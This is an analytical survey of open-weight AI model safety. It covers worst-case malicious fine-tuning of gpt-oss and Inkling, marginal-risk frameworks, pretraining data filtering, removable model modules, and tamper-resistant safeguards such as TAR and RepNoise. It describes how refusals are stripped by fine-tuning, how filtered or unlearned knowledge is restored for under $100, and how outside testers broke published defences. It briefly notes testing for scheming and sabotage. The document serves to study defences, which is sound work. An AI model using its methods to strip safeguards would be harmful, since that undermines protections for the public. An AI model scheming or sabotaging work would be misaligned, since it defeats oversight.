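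Researchers tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it answered. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. With safeguards in place, most of the models answered fewer than 5% of the requests, so their scores stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. Without safeguards, the models answered up to 95%, a rate at which the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. A test with safeguards in place would therefore make the largest model look about as safe as the smallest, although it could do more harm once somebody removed its refusals. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern.

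The scores are rough because the multiple-choice questions are harmless, and a model may do worse on dangerous ones. Random guessing would also score about 0.25. The increase in scores with model size is more informative than any single score, though it comes from only two model families, both now old.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), assumes an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

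The researchers used adversarial fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. They first trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on biology tasks, using a web browser, and separately on cybersecurity puzzles.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below that level too.

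| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on making biological weapons | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

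The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer. The altered version beat the experts' score of about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in lab procedures, even after training on that skill.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

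The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. The altered model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. More attempts would have helped, but the researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a copy of some code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk getting caught.

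OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models, and that its release posed a small additional risk. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. An error in that direction is reasonable when deciding whether a release is safe, because it overstates the added risk.

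Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were fairly small and the surrounding software was simple. The researchers also didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. "Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI managed to produce before release, while attackers can keep trying for years with better tools.

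A more basic problem is that OpenAI didn't disclose its biology thresholds for the "High" level. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for "High", but OpenAI said only that it had set the biology thresholds in advance. The missing thresholds matter because o3 was already close to "High". It had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in lab procedures. Outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not how far below the threshold it was.

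METR considered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report and asked METR to remove one passage, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used a similar approach for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test.

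The company first ran its own tests, which covered weapons and cyberattacks, a wide range of other misuse, and harmful requests made in 17 languages through text, images or audio. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, which can reveal whether a model refuses requests just because they look suspicious.

Four outside organisations then tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including some about suicide and eating disorders. Far.ai tested their weapons and cyber abilities. Apollo Research looked for signs that the models would scheme, sabotage work or recognise that they were being tested.

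Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of its model to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. The copies were no more capable than existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

The fine-tuning test was less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the copies to stop refusing, but not to become better at biology or hacking. It also published no scores and didn't name the comparison models, so readers can't check how close the results were. The outside testers make the conclusion more credible, although the company only summarizes their findings.

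Both companies relied on much the same argument, that people could already download something about as dangerous. But by the time Thinking Machines published its account at the end of July 2026, people could download GLM-5.2, a far stronger model than those OpenAI had used for comparison a year earlier. The argument can therefore justify releasing a much more dangerous model in 2026 than in 2025.

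### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. If an open model only repeats what a would-be poisoner can read on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers sound alarming.

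Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. One of their examples, from early 2024, is using open models to find software flaws automatically.

1. Identify the threat. The attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or governments, looking for flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs to find only one useful flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them.
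3. Describe the existing defences. Companies search their own code with the same tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. A hosted model wouldn't necessarily be safer, since its host would struggle to tell a criminal's search for flaws from a security professional's.
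5. Consider how easily defences can adapt. Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems. Researchers had already used such models to extend the reach of one popular fuzzer.
6. State the assumptions. The estimate assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models don't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

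Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long been able to produce such images, but open models fine-tuned to depict a particular person made them much easier for non-experts to create. There were already documented victims, and the models were small enough to run on a phone or laptop, so nobody could stop them from spreading.

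The conclusion about software flaws shows why an estimate needs a date. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes into working attacks on Firefox, which makes it much harder to assume that the balance between attack and defence is stable. Readers can at least use the sixth step to see which assumptions to recheck.

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a high-level consensus that governments and researchers should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that of existing alternatives. But this method doesn't specify which alternative to compare against. A model may add a lot to what people can find with a search engine, less to what they can get from a jailbroken hosted model, and nothing to what they can do with an open-weight model released a month earlier. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared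 with closed ones.

A developer also can't decide whether to publish a model from marginal risk alone. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How small increases add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the risk of some harm by 5% over everything already available. Each can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, but together they multiply the risk by

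1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

The risk has risen by about 63% without any developer making a decision that looks reckless. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's gpt-oss decision on these grounds, calling the comparison a moving target. Wallace and colleagues had already warned of this in the study itself, writing that developers should also consider absolute risk because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps.

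The calculation assumes that every model adds something new. Ten models with identical abilities would add very little after the first. The calculation also leaves out improvements in defence, which could cancel some of the increase. But open-weight models keep getting more capable, so the objection is hard to dismiss.

One solution is to measure every release against a fixed starting point. If the limit were a 25% increase over that point, the first four models in the example would pass, with a total increase of about 22%, and the fifth would fail. Its developer could fairly complain that the model adds no more risk than the first one did. Holding back a model would also achieve little if a competitor published a similar one a week later. A fixed limit therefore works best when many developers accept it, while the marginal risk approach doesn't require wide acceptance.

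### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues combines marginal risk with limits on acceptable overall risk. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes some of the most capable open-weight models. The table shows how publishing a model's weights affects each of the framework's four dimensions.

| Dimension | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
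| Deployment environment: where and under what supervision the model runs | The host sets the conditions | Conditions vary, and there may be no supervision |
| Threat source: who or what could cause harm | The host can restrict and ban users | Anyone can download the model or a changed copy |
| Enabling capability: what the model can do that makes the harm possible | What the model does as the host runs it | The most that a well-resourced team could make it do |
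| Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Depends on existing defences | Defenders can also download and adapt the model |

A release is unacceptable when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release today might therefore be acceptable in two years if, for example, hospitals have become much harder to hack.

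The first three dimensions also explain why Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open release. A model that can guide a fairly unskilled person through a break-in at a company may be tolerable with a host's safeguards in place, but too dangerous once anyone can download it, or a copy whose refusals a professional team has removed.

The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for copies without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with additional protections, so the developer restricts access or widens it gradually. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, everyone else has to strengthen their defences.

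To address compounding, Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers regularly check whether the combined effect of past releases calls for a different threshold. This is sensible, but it depends on developers being willing to tighten their own rules when doing so would put them at a disadvantage to competitors.

The framework leaves a lot to judgment. It combines the four dimensions without a formula, and two developers acting in good faith could put the same model in different zones. They could also disagree about resilience, which is very hard to measure. Z.ai has a commercial interest in where the boundaries between zones are set, although it has practical experience that most academic authors lack.

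Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because selected security partners evaluated it before the public got the weights. But Anthropic's researchers later bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques, so the case for publishing it had to be based on what the model could do without safeguards.

### Matching the tests to the risk

Worst-case testing can be expensive, and it would make little sense to spend heavily on it for a small model with weak capabilities. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue for evaluation in proportion to risk. They say most existing tests were designed for closed models and miss the risks specific to publishing weights. A developer can run many such tests and still learn little about what people could do with a modified copy.

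In the European Commission's summary, an evaluation is proportionate if it provides enough information about a specific risk, a less burdensome test would not provide comparable information, and the information justifies the burden. A test of how often an open-weight model refuses fails the first condition if the risk comes from people who will remove the refusals. Testing every small model by training it on advanced hacking would probably fail the third.

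Removing a model's refusals is cheap enough that almost any developer could test a copy without them. Training that copy to be better at a dangerous task costs more, and makes most sense for models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and simpler checks for open models well below that level.

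Few developers report tests that meet such a standard. Dombrowski and colleagues found that by mid-2025, Meta had said it assessed its Llama models for weapons risks but had published neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 briefly covered safety subjects such as fraud and privacy, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations at all. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models similar in ability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without comparable tests.

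Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they counted, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't rely on those results.

Developers have little reason to publish more. A company that reports a worrying result invites criticism and perhaps a delayed release, while a competitor that runs no tests has no such result to explain. Outside researchers can supply some of the missing results by downloading a model and tampering with it, but most of them can't start until the weights are public.

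## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model?

If a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, its developer can keep the weights private. The developer can also try to train a model that never learns the dangerous material, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. Developers usually do this by filtering the training data.

### How filtering works

Filtering takes harmful documents out of the huge collection of text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer has to:

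1. Define the unwanted domain, for example ways to make a virus more contagious, but not how vaccines work.
2. Screen every document cheaply, usually by searching for keywords.
3. Run a slower and more accurate classifier on the documents that the screen flags.
4. Remove what the classifier judges harmful, and usually add harmless text so that the total stays the same.
5. Train the model from scratch.
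6. Test what the model knows about the unwanted domain, test its general ability separately, and compare both with a model trained on unfiltered text.

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only after a long training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to start again.

When harmful documents are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose 0.1% of a developer's 500 million documents are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 475,000 harmful documents and about 25 million harmless ones.

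| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 500,000 | 499.5 million |
| Removed | 475,000 | about 25 million |
| Left in | 25,000 | about 474.5 million |

The filter removes about 53 harmless documents for every harmful one. Many of the harmless ones are probably ordinary biology and medicine, which look most like the harmful material. The developer could make the filter more lenient, but then more than 25,000 harmful documents would stay in. Nobody knows how many harmful documents would be too many. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

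Removing only the harmful passages wastes less text. Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Such models are too small to learn much that is dangerous, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve biology. A classifier labeled each token, and training skipped the medical ones. The largest model became as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead made it only as bad as one trained with about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is still very small.

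### The Deep Ignorance study

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on larger models and then tried hard to undo it. The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biological weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

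The keyword screen used terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest, using about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

The researchers compared two filters. The stricter one removed every document that the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase with more specialised text. The other filter did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5%.

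Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' general abilities, including common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of subjects other than biology. But the filtered models knew substantially less about topics related to biological weapons. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did about as well as guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though some methods applied after training lowered those scores further.

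Even the unfiltered model had limited dangerous knowledge. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. To correct for this shortcut, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Still, the study shows that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a weak model, and a much stronger model might fill more of the gaps by reasoning.

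The most important result is that the filtered models resisted tampering for up to 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens, when the researchers fine-tuned them on the same 24,453 documents to teach them the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back any of the knowledge. That matters for ordinary deployers, whose fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals but would be unlikely to teach it virology.

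O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard for less than $100.

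Collecting the data is harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect. A person who can assemble and check such a collection also needs the model's help less than a novice does. But if one person shares the collection, or a model trained on it, no one else has to repeat the work.

Filtering gives little protection when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins rather than text. Biologists use these models to make predictions, such as how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins.

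At first the filter worked fairly well. Larger models predict the effects of mutations better, but on viral proteins the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. On other proteins they improved 99% as much. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences from a public database, and the lost performance returned. For the largest model this took at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be enormously higher to stop a determined group.

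### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. It showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. As in the Deep Ignorance study, the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so the filter's effect on a stronger model is uncertain. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

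The researchers did find that a classifier's test results can be very misleading. They compared six methods on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of harmful content and ask it to flag matches, but this was too expensive to run on the whole collection. A much smaller classifier did nearly as well, so they used that and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. With the second check, filtering stopped working, and the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers think real documents may differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer that tested only its classifier, and not the trained model, would have chosen the wrong filter.

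OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data, especially for hazardous biological knowledge, according to the model card, as quoted by Fortune (2025). Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study as evidence that the filter was ineffective. In that study, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model for biology, after which it scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some tests.

The filter may have missed too much, or removed the wrong things. Another possible reason is that Wallace and colleagues trained the altered model with a web browser, so it could look up some of what it had never learned. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on the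 Deep Ignorance study, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims.

Not every developer filters for dangerous knowledge even now. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training. It lists filters for individual harms as future work.

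### Knowledge supplied at run time

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and put the summary in the prompt with the question. The filtered models did well because they could read the facts in the summary, even though they had never learned them in training.

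This is a serious limitation now that so many models work as agents and can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that users could find anything a model finds with a search engine, so the model adds little. That is true of a single fact, but a model can also explain a difficult paper, compare it with ten others and answer questions when an experiment fails. A novice may need that help more than the paper itself.

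Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped the models from using the summaries, but none of the defences the researchers tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The same limitation can be useful for a hosted model. A host could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for researchers it has vetted.

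### Facts, attitudes and skills

Filtering seems to work best on specialised facts. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology consists of particular experimental findings, such as which reagents work under which conditions. A model has to get these from documents, because it can't easily deduce them. The company adds that a sufficiently capable model might work them out anyway, and considers the question open.

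Unlike dangerous knowledge, a tendency to be insulting or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on specific documents in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from that data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. One suggested reason is that a model has to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it.

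In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the resulting worry that a model ignorant of a subject would also be worse at refusing questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the need to understand harm applies to attitudes but not to precise knowledge.

Filtering also seems to be more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues report that it has worked for whole fields of science but not for niche topics. This may be because documents on related subjects contain most of the same information as those on the niche topic. If so, a developer that wants to remove one dangerous technique may have to remove much of the field around it, including parts that doctors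 and students need.

Hacking is probably the hardest case. A model has to recognise a flaw in a program to repair it, and an attacker needs the same ability to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering. A developer could remove tutorials on writing malware, but a model also learns how programs fail from ordinary code and discussions of bugs. Removing all of that would ruin it as a programming assistant. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox by studying fixes that Mozilla had published, and filtering its training data could not have kept it from seeing those fixes.

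### Models with removable parts

A developer may want to offer a capability to some users and withhold it from others. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each group. Since 2024, researchers have been developing ways to confine a capability to one part of a model, which the developer can remove before publishing the weights.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control which weights learn from which data. Normally, every document can change every weight. With gradient routing, a document about virology might change only a small set of weights reserved for virology. The developer later deletes those weights or sets them to zero.

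Confining knowledge to a removable part of the model can work despite some of the filter's mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with part of the model reserved for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part, whereas with an ordinary filter, a missed document trains the whole model. The researchers then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined biology in the same way, which made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. After they removed the biology part, restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, about the same as with strict filtering. Restoring it took only 13 million tokens with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

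In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules can be kept or removed, so a single training run gives 16 possible combinations. At every size they tried, removing modules worked about as well as filtering the training data.

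The attack in these tests was mild, though. The researchers used about half a million tokens to try to restore each subject, compared with 300 million in the Deep Ignorance study. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. They don't know whether later stages of training would blur the separation.

All these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead changed finished models, including ones with 26 and 35 billion weights. The models were "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text, and steers such text towards them. The developer then removes these experts and suppresses the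 hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio in percent. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Experts removed, remaining knowledge suppressed | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
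| Fine-tuned with the experts put back, which are then removed | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the result is better than that of every older method they tried that left the model usable. But that row describes fine-tuning by the developer, who still has the removed experts and can let them absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the row above is the relevant one for an open-weight release. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the suppression step, so only the effect of removing the experts lasted.

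This was ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material. An attacker who fine-tuned the model on virology papers would presumably recover more. Fine-tuning recovered less of the missing cybersecurity knowledge. On a similar test, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 28.2% before fine-tuning and 35.9% after, compared with 57.6% for the original. But that test is multiple-choice, and a model that does badly on it might still be able to find a flaw in code it is given.

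## Can safeguards be trained to resist removal?

After training a model, a developer can't filter the training data without starting again, but it can try to make the model's safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make removal slow or expensive.

The model also has to stay useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that a developer could make a model completely safe by overwriting its weights with random numbers, but nobody would want it. Ordinary fine-tuning has to keep working too, which is harder to achieve because a hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes changes the weights in much the same way as an attacker does.

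Researchers usually measure how hard safeguards are to remove by counting the training steps needed. In each step, a program runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can run 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They don't try to stop anyone who can spend a large share of the original training cost, because that person could train a model without safeguards.

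### Removing or scrambling what a model knows

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer collects a "forget set", such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then trains the model further to make it worse at predicting the forget set while preserving its performance on the retain set. Some methods train the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word when given hazardous text. Others change how the model represents that text internally.

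Fine-tuning usually restores the unlearned knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model that initially scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in the Deep Ignorance study. The three most effective methods reduced the score to between 30% and 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised the average score to between 61% and 66%.

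Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains a model so that the numbers it computes at each layer turn into random noise when it processes harmful text. This is meant to leave less information for later fine-tuning to use. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), its developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

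### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues took a more direct approach. Their method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that the attacks achieve less. The training minimises

a · L_ordinary(θ) + b · E[L_harm(attack(θ))]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and each L is a loss, a number that training tries to reduce.

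- L_ordinary is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and processes it internally much as it did before.
- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model.
- L_harm is low when the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous subject. For weapons knowledge, that means it is as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text.
- E means the average over different simulated attacks.
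- a and b set the balance between usefulness and resistance.

For biology, the researchers set a to 1 and b to 4. A 0.1 reduction in the loss after an attack would therefore offset an increase of up to 0.4 in the ordinary loss.

The procedure has one loop inside another:

1. Copy the current model.
2. In the inner loop, fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Calculate L_harm for the attacked copy, and work out which changes to the weights would reduce it.
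4. Repeat this with other simulated attacks and average the results.
5. Calculate L_ordinary for the model itself.
6. In the outer loop, adjust the model's weights to reduce the weighted sum, discard the copies and start again. The researchers did this 750 times for weapons knowledge.

In the third step, TAR treats the difference between the copy and the original as fixed and applies to the original the correction that would have helped the copy. This approximation avoids tracing how a small change in the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far too much computing.

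The choice of L_harm mattered a lot. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go badly, it learned to disrupt the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model disrupted the simulated attack from start to finish.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their method, TAR, resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the final version of the paper, the protected model's average WMDP-Bio score after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack was 35.2%, about half the unprotected model's score. The protection reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The researchers also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable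 against some types of fine-tuning.

### Why the early claims were too strong

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues retested the published RepNoise and TAR models, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the models could resist. They found that small changes to the tests could make both defences fail.

| Weakness in the original tests | What the new tests found |
|---|---|
| Too few repeats | When the researchers ran each attack five times, the best runs brought TAR's biology score above 60%. Some runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the unprotected one. |
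| Reliance on one training program | Attacks worked more consistently with a widely used program than with the developers' own. |
| Too few variants of each attack | A slightly different attack defeated TAR much more reliably. |
| One question format | An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology test in the standard format, but over 45% when the same questions came as a chat. |
| Missed side effects | TAR reduced the model's score on school maths problems from 74% to 5%. |

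Repeated tests matter because an attacker can keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, a single test will probably make the defence look successful, but someone who tries five times has about a 67% chance of breaking it. The final version of the TAR paper reports the average of three runs of each attack, which still doesn't show how well the best run did.

The maths result is probably the most damaging. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, TAR reduced the model's score from 66% to 55%, which a developer might accept in return for better security. But when the model had to write its own answers, they were often nonsense. A new version of TAR, released after an error in the training data was corrected, fixed the weakness with the chat format, but it too gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On one test of general harmful requests,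 the new version complied 32% of the time, compared with 22% before the protection was added.

Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims about such defences, though they don't conclude that the defences are worthless. Makers of safes already make narrow claims. One standard rating, for example, certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model's developer could similarly state which kinds of tampering its safeguard resists, and for how long.

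### What outside testers find now

According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences still often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples or steps, but when other researchers test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Most of these methods train against a narrow range of attacks, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

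Even safeguards that live up to the stronger claims may offer little protection. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable data may be harder, at least for weapons knowledge, but it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) made the tests easier to compare. They put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, and searched for the most effective version of each. They measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, the researchers could produce models that complied with everything but had lost most of their abilities and wouldn't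 be much use to a criminal.

Every model failed to resist tampering, including the five with special defences, and the worst attack on each produced a harm score above 0.74. One of these defences, TAR, reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model it protected scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. In a smaller experiment, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the others.

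Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the strongest attacks. Two of them reduced the general knowledge scores of Llama models to below 0.10 and still left most of the harm possible.

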